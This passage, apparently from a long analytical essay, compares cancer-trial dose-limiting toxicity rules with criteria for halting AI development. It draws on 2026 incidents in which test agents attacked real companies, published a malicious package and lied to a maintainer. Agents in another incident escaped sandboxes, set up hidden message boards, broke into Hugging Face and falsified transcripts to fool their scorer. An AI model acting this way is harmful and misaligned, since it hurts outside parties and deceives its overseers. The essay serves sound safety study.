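| Worst effect only | 0.5 | 1 | Grade 3 patient |
| Square root of the sum of squares | √(3 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 | 1 | Grade 3 patient, narrowly |
| Sum (toxicity burden score) | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 | Grade 2 patient |

The square-root rule comes from Ezzalfani, Zohar and colleagues (2013), in *Dose-finding designs using a novel quasi-continuous endpoint for multiple toxicities*. They asked an expert clinician what to do after various imaginary cohorts of three. In one cohort, the first patient had grade 2 effects on the kidneys, nerves and blood, the second had two grade 1 effects and a grade 3 effect on the blood, and the third had none. None of these effects was a DLT under the definition they used, so the 3+3 design would raise the dose, but the clinician would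 have repeated it. The score also leads to repeating the dose, because it includes the effects that the DLT count leaves out.

*Adaptive Estimation of Personalized Maximum Tolerated Dose* sets out another formula, in which a patient's worst grade determines the band their score falls in. Further effects can raise the score within that band but never into the next one, so no number of grade 2 effects can outweigh one grade 3 effect.

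Choosing a formula requires judging how bad different kinds of illness are, and that judgment can't be made mathematically. *Adverse Event Burden Score*, which proposes a similar weighted sum, acknowledges that the weights "are subjective". Using a score therefore moves the argument from the threshold to the weights, where outsiders will find it harder to follow. Ezzalfani and colleagues leave death out of their score because they think a safety committee should decide directly how to respond to it.

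Adding up the severity of every event would work poorly for AI agents. A patient can have only so many side effects, but a developer may log millions of agent actions a week. If each trivial overstep carried even a tiny weight, the total would mostly reflect how much people had used the system, and one real attack could barely change it. A rule based on the worst event, with a separate provision for recurring moderate events, avoids this problem.

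### When the signal is a rate

Many AI warning signs are reported as percentages. In September 2026, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that AISI had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulation, with the company's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

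A percentage like this combines two decisions that clinical trials keep separate. Investigators first decide how severe an event must be to count as a DLT, and then how many patients may have one. The 29.2% figure already depends on a severity threshold, because it covers only completed attacks, but someone still has to decide what rate is too high. Counting attempts as well could only raise the figure.

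The clinical limits don't help here, because a developer following the 3+3 design would move to the next step about half the time even if the event rate were 29.2%. That next step may involve thousands of runs, so even a low rate could produce many events. The table's figures hold only if runs are independent, which they often aren't.

| Rate per run | Expected attacks in 1,000 runs | Chance of at least one in 10 runs | Clean runs needed to rule out this rate |
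|---|---|---|---|
| 29.2% | 292 | 97% | 9 |
| 6.3% | 63 | 48% | about 46 |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1% | about 3,000 |

The last column gives the number of runs without an attack that testers need to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true attack rate is below the listed rate. That number is roughly 3 divided by the listed rate. A developer that promised to stay below one attack in a million runs would need about three million runs without an attack to show it, so a criterion can easily require more runs than anyone can carry out.

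Like the 8% rate from AISI's hacking exercise, these figures don't show how often ordinary users would encounter such attacks. They are most useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and the increase from 6.3% to 29.2% in that comparison is hard to dismiss. A halting criterion could specify the test and its settings, and be met by any model whose rate is, say, at least twice its predecessor's.

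Doctors sometimes use relative thresholds of this kind. *Clinical aspects of a phase I trial of 5,6-dimethylxanthenone-4-acetic acid (DMXAA)* describes a trial in which a one-grade worsening of a patient's pre-existing nerve damage in the hands or feet triggered extra caution. But if each model is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before, the rate could climb a long way without ever crossing a relative threshold, so the criterion also needs an absolute ceiling.

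Both of AISI's rates look clearly too high to accept for an action as serious as an unrequested attack on outsiders. An employee who attacked a stranger's computers on one assignment in sixteen would be fired. Reasonable people could disagree about a rate of 0.1%. Whether it is acceptable should depend on how many runs the developer plans and what prevents the model from reaching real targets.

### What counts as serious in law

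Lawmakers have also written severity thresholds, mostly to decide which incidents companies must report. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: deaths or injuries from stolen or altered model weights, deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The fourth, which requires no injury, applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

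The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers more kinds of harm. Its serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, serious cybersecurity breaches, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code also in effect ranks these incidents by how quickly a company must report them, allowing two days for infrastructure disruption, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most of the rest. The deadline is presumably shorter for a breach than for a death because a breach can still spread.

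In AISI's exercise, the Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project and lied to the maintainer. If a developer's own agent did the same, it would not, on a plain reading, be a critical safety incident under California law, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent deceived a stranger rather than its developer. Under the European code, the developer could argue that there was no serious breach because the maintainer refused the code.

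High thresholds are defensible for reporting, since regulators don't want a report about every minor incident. They would be poor criteria for halting, because most are met only after people have been hurt. Drug regulators separate the two purposes. They call an event "serious" if, for example, it kills a patient or puts one in hospital, and sponsors must report it. A separate grade measures intensity, and an event can be severe enough to count as a dose-limiting toxicity without being serious in the regulator's sense. California and the EU largely let developers set the thresholds that would affect scaling.

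### Yellow lines and red lines

Some schemes have two thresholds. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Between the two, developers strengthen safeguards and control the model's release. Beyond the red line, they suspend development or deployment.

The DMXAA trial had a similar rule for blood counts. If a patient's neutrophils fell below 1.0 billion per litre, the investigators treated three more patients at the same dose. Only a fall below 0.5 billion counted as a DLT. The 1.0 billion threshold was useful because the protocol required a specific action when a patient crossed it. A warning threshold that only requires people to "monitor closely" may not change what they do.

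*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (Lee, 2026), a working paper from the AI Integrity Organization, sorts warning signs in models' stated priorities into two tiers. Seven models answered about 397,000 forced-choice questions, for example about whether security or fairness should win in a given situation. For each signal, a model gets a "Watch Signal" if it shows either an abnormal ranking or an unusually large gap, and a "Confirmed Risk" if it shows both. The word "confirmed" is too strong, since Lee notes that nobody has yet validated the link between these rankings and what models do in free-form use. The thresholds also come from the same seven models, so if the whole industry drifted in one direction, the scheme could treat the drift as normal.

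### An illustrative scale

There is no accepted equivalent of the CTCAE for AI agents. The scale below is only an illustration of what one might look like for unauthorised actions.

| Grade | Illustrative meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent exceeds its instructions inside the test environment, does not hide it, and affects nothing outside |
| 2 | The agent affects something outside its task, but the effect is small and easy to undo |
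| 3 | The agent attempts serious harm to outsiders or deceives people to get its way, but the attempt fails or takes place in simulation |
| 4 | The agent gains access to outsiders' real systems, or disables monitoring |
| 5 | The agent causes death or other serious damage that nobody can reverse |

Applying it to a few cases shows how much depends on the cutoff. The cases come from the 2026 incidents and tests, except the file, which is invented.

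| Event | Grade | Counts at grade 2 and above | Counts at grade 3 and above | Counts at grade 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reads a file outside its task folder | 1 | No | No | No |
| An agent leaves public messages that invite others to reuse its accounts | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| A model completes an unrequested attack in simulation | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent submits malicious code to a real project, and the maintainer refuses it | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
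| A model breaks into outsiders' systems during a misconfigured exercise | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Raising the threshold from grade 3 to grade 4 would exclude both the GitHub attack and every simulated attack. GPT-6 Astra's rate in AISI's test would fall from 29.2% to zero, even though its behavior would be the same. Lowering the threshold to grade 2 would add the public messages, and probably many minor incidents that developers would soon learn to ignore.

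Grade 3 seems the best threshold, because at grade 4 the first event that counts would already be a break-in that harms someone else. The vemurafenib trial suggests that it would be useful to also count grade 2 events that persist after the developer has tried to fix them. An agent that keeps opening accounts nobody asked for, through several rounds of correction, may be a worse sign than a single failed attack.

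The wording would still cause arguments. In AISI's exercise, the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where a member of the public had opened its code. The incident is grade 4 if that disposable environment counts as an outsider's "real system", and grade 3 if it doesn't. Simulated attacks are also hard to grade. They harm nobody, so a scale based only on consequences would put them at grade 1, and developers would lose the warnings that are easiest to obtain. The illustrative scale puts them at grade 3 because it is based on what the agent tried to do, but this gives a model that correctly recognises a simulation the same grade as one that mistakes it for reality.

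### Precise lines and the risks they stand for

Adding detail would settle some of these arguments, but it has drawbacks. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked about red lines for AI that automates AI research, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. The interviewees were divided on whether such lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems.

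One problem was how to specify a red line. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure, and the benchmark scores that are easy to measure may have little to do with the danger. A forecasting researcher explained that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. Others worried that a line drawn too early could block useful work, and one company researcher expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Several preferred mandatory reporting, which would let people decide as events unfold.

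The interviews can't show how common these views are. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, the sample was not random, and the conversations took place before the incidents of 2026. The objection about drift is stronger for capabilities than for actions, because a benchmark score is several steps away from any harm, whereas "submits malicious code to a project outside the task" describes something close to the harm. Even so, a developer could train a model to avoid exactly that action in that test and learn little about its behaviour elsewhere.

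A former researcher at a frontier company called crude lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Applying a simple line without regard to context will sometimes stop a harmless project, but it also keeps launch dates, competitors' progress and persuasive executives from influencing the decision. Outsiders can check whether a company obeyed the line, as they can with a count of DLTs. Cancer investigators may have had good medical reasons in all 41 instances where they added or dropped DLTs after the fact, but readers of the published results usually can't tell.

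A threshold that is easy to check can also stay in use after the conditions that justified it have changed. Postel-Vinay traces the grade 3 rule to conventional chemotherapy and considers it unsuitable for targeted drugs. In *Dose-Seeking Phase I Trials for Currently Approved Molecular-Targeted Therapies in the USA*, Kotecki, Awada and colleagues (2016) examined 53 trials of targeted drugs that had won approval. They found that the definitions of dose-limiting toxicity still resembled those for chemotherapy, and that most did not address the side effects investigators should have expected from the way the drugs work.

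## How is it decided that the AI system caused the event?

An event can be severe enough to count and still have nothing to do with the drug. Doctors therefore record how likely the drug is to have caused each event, usually on a five-step scale: unrelated, unlikely, possible, probable or definite. They consider whether the event followed a dose and whether the cancer or another medicine explains it better. Sometimes they stop the drug to see whether the problem goes away, and occasionally restart it to see whether the problem comes back.

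### Where doctors set the bar

Many protocols require as little evidence of causation as the Chicago trial did. The prostate cancer protocol *Quick efficacy seeking trial (QuEST1)*, which combines up to four experimental drugs, requires only that an event be "possibly attributable to study drugs". But it excludes toxicities of grade 3 or higher that doctors already associate with any one of the drugs, because the investigators want to find harms that the combination adds.

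The exclusion is partly reasonable, because one more case of a rash that a drug is known to cause is little evidence about the combination. But the investigators are looking for "increased or unexpected" toxicities, and on a plain reading of the exclusion, a combination that tripled the rate of a known severe rash would produce no extra DLTs.

Mistakes about cause can change the dose a trial recommends. Suppose a drug causes DLTs in 10% of patients and the illness independently causes equally severe events in 15%. If doctors can't tell the two apart and count them all, they record a rate of 1 − (0.90 × 0.85), or 23.5%. The table applies the 3+3 formula to this case and three others.

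| Drug's true DLT rate | Doctors' mistake | Rate they record | Chance of escalating without the mistake | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Count events caused by the illness | 15% | 100% | 81% |
| 10% | Count events caused by the illness | 23.5% | 91% | 63% |
| 40% | Blame the illness for a quarter of DLTs | 30% | 31% | 49% |
| 40% | Blame the illness for half of DLTs | 20% | 31% | 71% |

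The illness causes events at every dose, so the false alarms add up. A harmless drug would have only a 44% chance of getting past four dose levels. If it didn't get past them, the estimated maximum tolerated dose would be too low, and later patients might receive too little of the drug to help them. Blaming the illness too readily is worse for patients in the trial, because the next cohort then gets a dose that is already harming people. Counting "possible" cases makes that error less likely but causes more false alarms.

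Doctors can also disagree about the grade, and in a group of six patients a single disputed event can decide whether the dose goes up. Patients rate 78 symptoms themselves on the National Cancer Institute's PRO-CTCAE questionnaire, and their answers do not always match their doctors' assessments. Few phase I trials use the questionnaire. Patients know best how bad their nausea is, but they usually can't tell whether the drug or the tumour is causing it.

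The people affected by an AI agent's actions may not notice anything. To attribute an event to the agent, someone has to establish whose system acted, whether the model or its test environment was responsible, and whether the model would do it again.

### Whose agent was it?

Unlike trial investigators, who know which drug they gave a patient, someone who runs a website may not know whose agent is visiting it. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, examined two such cases for Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems. In both, the agents sent their requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on demand.

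On 28 May and 9 June 2026, the archive recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada's search service. Whoever sent them was looking for records of divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen contained attack code instead of an ordinary query, and the attacks apparently failed.

In the other case, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June, including a basic attempt to slip a database command into a query. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Almost all of these used codes that matched a question about school bullying in DeepSearchQA, a public test of web research published by Google. The tag points to OpenAI, although anyone could have added it. The match suggests that nobody had asked the agents to hack anything.

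In the Canadian case, Cable and colleagues rely on the agents' resemblance to activity that Transluce had already attributed to OpenAI. The agents used the same archive, pursued similarly obscure facts and probed for weaknesses in the same way, all within a few weeks of that activity. The researchers say they do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI.

Their caution seems right, because resemblance is strong evidence only if other developers' agents behave differently, and outsiders don't know whether they do. Several companies could be training agents on the same kind of research question, and those agents might find the same archive. According to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website*, OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials. Canada's cyber security agency saw no sign that anyone had compromised government systems.

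Under a "possibly attributable" standard, the Canadian attempts would count against OpenAI's agents unless the company could rule them out. That standard would be too weak for a fine or a public accusation, but it is reasonable for an internal halting criterion. Only OpenAI can search its records for requests about Canadian divorces. If the records are missing, the company also has a monitoring problem.

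Naming the company wouldn't be enough either, because a large developer runs many models and versions at once, and halting the wrong one would leave the one that caused the event running. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards switched on.

### The model or the test?

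Nobody disputes whose models were involved in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises built by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for developers. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions wrongly stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on where the model could look.

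| Model | What it did | What happened when the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Stated in its reasoning that the company was real, and continued in all four |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry of Python software; 15 real systems ran it | Briefly considered that the registry was real, then reasoned that it was simulated |
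| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

In the Opus 4.7 case, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The Mythos 5 package collected login details from a security company that had installed it to check for malware, and the model used them to get further into that company's systems. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

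Anthropic first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software and set-up around the model). This view has some support, because other developers had similar trouble with Irregular's exercises. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Meta's Muse hacked another company after a misconfiguration in one of Irregular's tests gave it access to the internet. An OpenAI model attacked a real website in a misconfigured Irregular exercise because the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) quotes. This pattern is a reason to inspect the exercises, just as doctors would want to inspect a clinic where patients on three different drugs had the same reaction.

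Such a break-in can take little skill. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability. It guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Anthropic's models also used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Poor security allowed these attacks to succeed, but it doesn't explain why the models attempted them.

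A misconfiguration doesn't excuse a model in the way that QuEST1 excuses a new combination for an old drug's side effects. The old drug causes its known side effects without help from the new one, whereas an open internet connection doesn't cause an attack on its own. The misconfiguration is more like the inherited enzyme deficiency that makes the malaria drug primaquine dangerous. Primaquine can destroy red blood cells in people with the deficiency, while most other people take it safely. Doctors still regard this as an effect of primaquine, and they test patients for the deficiency before prescribing it. Developers should likewise check that a test environment is sealed, but the model's behaviour is still relevant if the seal is faulty.

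The excuse covers part of what happened. In a properly sealed exercise, attacking a machine that bears the target's name is the correct move. A model's first contact with a real company therefore mostly shows that someone forgot to close a connection, and reveals little about the model. Its behaviour after evidence has built up that the target is real is much more informative. The three models differed in this behaviour, but they also faced different exercises, so the incidents alone can't show which model was safest.

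Anthropic changed its assessment within weeks. By the end of August, it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based only on what they had written. Under a halting criterion, the July judgement would have supported repairing the test environment and carrying on, whereas the September one gives a reason to hold back the model.

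### One bad run or a tendency?

AI researchers can return a model to an exact earlier state and replay an incident from there many times. If they change one detail and the harmful action disappears, that detail probably mattered. Doctors can stop and restart a drug, but they can't return a patient to an exact earlier state.

Anthropic used this method on the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. The researchers first checked whether the model could have told that the systems were real. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the record, and the copies classed 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The results usually contained enough information to show that the systems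 were real, but something about the long series of events beforehand led the model to misread it.

The researchers then added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing its package. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45%, roughly the same share as before. A mistaken belief therefore can't be the whole explanation for its behaviour.

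One change that did work was inserting a line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet. In every replay, the model then stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This is more encouraging than AISI's GitHub experiment, in which even 16 pieces of evidence did not stop Mythos 5. The two experiments began from different incidents and used different kinds of evidence, so a warning that works in one setting may fail in another.

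Reminders about the rules also became less effective as the model kept working. When a message limiting the model to the systems named in its task came immediately before its next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when it had taken one step since the message, and in 40% when it had taken three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity makes it likely to continue.

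The other two models show that a single run can make a model look worse or better than it is. Opus 4.7 looked worst in July because it carried on after identifying a real company. In replays, however, it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. It seems to have recklessly assumed it had permission, which clearer instructions might partly fix. The internal research model had looked best because it stopped unprompted, but it continued the attack in most replays, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

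Replays have a weakness too, because they begin partway through a run that has often already gone wrong, and the model may just continue the pattern. Anthropic therefore also built a complete simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The scenario was the same for each model, so the difference must come from the models. A faulty test therefore can't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior, though even the lower rate is concerning.

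The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. But it did not find a single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in its reinforcement learning records but did not become more common as training went on.

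This evidence suggests that Mythos 5 had a repeatable tendency to continue a hacking task against outsiders when its instructions were loose and the usual safeguards were off. It does not show that the model would attack anyone during ordinary office work, which Anthropic considers unlikely. A finding about an AI model can be limited to particular circumstances, just as a warning on a drug's label can be limited to patients with one particular condition.

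### The lesson of the signing chimpanzees

Some researchers doubt that AI incidents and experiments can support even modest conclusions about tendencies. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues work at AISI, which later investigated Mythos 5.

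A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers who had raised such animals almost as children collected the impressive moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, did with its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs, and that Nim was begging for an orange in its longest sequence, which was 16 signs long.

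Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the AI work. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who tell the story usually leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. A study of cheating at chess defined a "hack" to include unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

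Missing control conditions are a deeper problem. In one well-known experiment, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. That result is equally consistent with the models simply following instructions. Other studies gave a model two conflicting goals inside a sinister story, such as finishing its task or allowing itself to be shut down. The critics point out that a model wavering between two dessert recommendations would show the same pattern without alarming anyone. They also object to words like "pretending", which imply that the model has a settled identity, when it can play many roles.

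Summerfield and colleagues respond to several objections in their paper. One is that anecdotes are good enough for finding worst cases. They agree that anecdotes can reveal a risk, but compare relying on them to judging a tennis player by one wrong line call, which might have been cheating or a mistake. Another objection is that AI models improve quickly and chimpanzees don't, and they concede that this sometimes justifies early publication. They also accept that a model's written reasoning can be suggestive, but warn against reading it as a literal record of thought.

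The 2026 investigations answer many of these objections. The attacks hit real organisations, so the evidence does not depend on a fictional story about an evil company. AISI and Anthropic report rates over many runs, and Anthropic compared replays with real evidence, fake evidence and no added evidence. The reminder experiment tests the dull hypothesis. Three steps after an explicit instruction to leave other systems alone, Mythos 5 failed to stop in 60% of replays, which is hard to describe as following instructions.

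Some of the weaknesses remain. Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the results and could not check them all by hand, so it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. Some of the effects are small. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers given just after a dangerous action and 17% of other answers, which is weak grounds for suspecting rationalisation. The terms "recklessness" and "motivated reasoning" still attribute mental states to the model. Anthropic found no hidden goals or attempts to conceal evidence in its own incidents, so they aren't scheming as the critics define it.

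A halting criterion can avoid much of this argument by describing actions. For example, investigators can check records to determine whether an agent uploaded malicious code to a public registry, without having to establish what the agent wanted or believed.

The objection most relevant to halting is that the stakes are too high to wait for good evidence, so researchers should accept any sign of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the importance of an outcome should not affect how scientists assess the evidence for it. They are right about the science, but a decision to halt can follow a different standard. Cancer investigators count a "possibly related" event without claiming that the drug caused it, and they can still call the cause uncertain when they publish. A developer could halt on the same basis while it runs the replays, but it would need to finish them, because a rule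 that permanently counts every doubtful event will eventually stop a harmless drug or AI system.

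## What happens when the event is discovered late?

A developer can't halt in response to an event until someone notices it. Clinical trials have the same difficulty, because events count as DLTs only if they occur within the DLT window. In the 155 trials of targeted drugs that Le Tourneau, Razak and colleagues reviewed, the median window was 28 days and the longest was 56. An illness that begins in the third month falls outside all of these windows, even if the drug clearly caused it.

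### Toxicity after the first cycle

In a study of 445 patients described by Postel-Vinay, who took targeted drugs in trials at two cancer centres in London and near Paris, more than half of the severe toxicities occurred after the first cycle. The larger study by Postel-Vinay and colleagues, with 2,084 patients, recorded 936 toxicities of grade 3 or worse in the first cycle and 1,087 in later ones. The first such toxicity came after cycle 1 for 18.6% of all patients (about 390 people), or about half of those who had a severe toxicity.

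Late events can have a large effect on a trial's estimates. With targeted drugs, first-cycle toxicity rates of 20% to 30% have corresponded to cumulative rates of roughly 47% to 66% after six cycles. If the risk had stayed the same in every cycle, the cumulative rates would have been 74% to 88%, so the risk evidently falls after the first cycle but does not disappear. A dose whose first-cycle rate is under a one-third limit may still harm most of the patients who stay on it.

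Chemotherapy combinations can also cause late harm. In the London data behind *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials*, 58% of the 24 patients who had a grade 3 event on these combinations had their first one after cycle 1. The figure for targeted drugs was three patients out of five, which is too few to compare. Patients also leave trials early, usually because their cancer has grown. Of 60 patients who started a targeted drug, 27 reached the third cycle and eight completed the sixth. A simple count therefore makes late toxicities look rarer than they would be among people who keep taking the drug.

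Readers of published trials often can't tell what toxicity appeared after the first treatment cycle. Rami, DuBois and Campbell (2024), in *Reporting and impact of subsequent cycle toxicities*, reviewed 489 phase I reports and found that only 47 gave any information on later DLTs. Of the 371 that recommended a dose for phase II, 89% did not mention whether later toxicity had affected the recommendation. Newer reports were less likely than older ones to include later toxicity.

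Paoletti and colleagues sent a survey to 400 investigators, and 87% of the 65 who responded favoured an assessment period longer than the first cycle, provided it did not slow enrolment. This condition is hard to meet in a 3+3 design, where each cohort waits for the previous one's assessment period to end. Those who responded may have cared about the problem more than those who didn't.

A compromise that also came out of the survey is to re-analyse all the safety data at the end of the trial before recommending a dose. Suppose that three patients complete the first cycle at 200 mg without a DLT, and the next cohort receives 330 mg. Two of the first three then become severely ill in their third month. The first-cycle rule doesn't count these events, but in the re-analysis the investigators would count two events among three patients at 200 mg and would probably recommend a lower dose. That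 protects future patients, but not those who have already taken 330 mg.

Some harm becomes clear only in much larger trials. Roda, Jimenez and Banerji (2016), in *Are Doses and Schedules of Small-Molecule Targeted Anticancer Drugs*, examined phase III results for approved targeted drugs given at the doses recommended in phase I. The reported rate of grade 3 or 4 adverse events was 40% with small-molecule drugs and 27% with antibodies. These figures include events the drugs didn't cause, so they can't be compared directly with a DLT limit, but they are a reminder that a recommended dose is still provisional.

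### Fialuridine

The best-known toxicity that a short observation window would have missed occurred in the 1993 trial of fialuridine, a drug for chronic hepatitis B. Patients in earlier studies had taken it for two or four weeks, with promising results. Investigators at the US National Institutes of Health then planned to treat 15 patients for 24 weeks and examine them every week or two. One patient's liver suddenly failed in the thirteenth week.

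The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but severe liver damage kept getting worse in seven patients. Five died and two survived after liver transplants, as McKenzie, Fried and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1995.

The fialuridine investigators were watching closely and acted as soon as they saw a problem. Theirs was not a dose-escalation trial, but a 28-day window would have recorded none of the liver failure. By the time the first patient fell ill, the others had taken enough of the drug that stopping could not save all of them. Fialuridine kept causing harm after it was stopped, whereas most discussions of halting AI development assume that a halt at least prevents further harm from the same cause.

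### The attack on Hugging Face

AI developers have no agreed window for counting events, so in principle they can count an event whenever they find it, but they may not find it in time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's technical report, published that August, traces the attack to ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure its models' maximum capability. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could download software packages from Artifactory, an internal store shared by many sandboxes.

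OpenAI's tests include 198 exercises that no model has ever solved, and some of them are probably impossible. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an internal research model, to be highly persistent, and it rarely gave up. The unsolved exercises are 22% of the set but 93% of those that agents later discussed with each other.

The behaviour had begun weeks earlier, in training. On 8 May, an agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch documents it needed but couldn't reach. On 12 May, another left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. A month later, agents doing ExploitGym exercises gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory, and their activity crashed it on 4 July.

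OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. The repair had closed particular routes, but the models were just as inclined to look for others. The new version no longer gave them shared login details, so they set up a second message board by writing messages in folder names.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their own login details when they processed it, and other agents soon copied the technique. By the afternoon, agents were running commands on those servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several clusters of machines. When the attack ended on 13 July, they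 had run code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that used the second board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents near the end of their budgets for experiments that would probably ruin their own exercises but might teach the group something. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they expected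 the results to be useful to their "peers".

### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, and says the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags themselves, but they held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained the wrong way.

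Both explanations describe cheating, but they lead to different precautions. If the agents wanted answers, a developer could keep the answers off the internet. If they wanted to know how they would be graded, anyone who might have that information is a potential target. The account by Wijk and colleagues is more convincing, because agents that could already generate the flags had little reason to steal them. But their inquiry was short, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and they had not seen OpenAI's own report before it came out.

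The agents' interest in the scorer also affects how far anyone can trust the records. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained a falsified passage, where the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. All of these cases were small. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. In both accounts, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not the staff, but someone reconstructing an event weeks later may depend on the same transcripts.

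### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. It reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The company knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model the system used.

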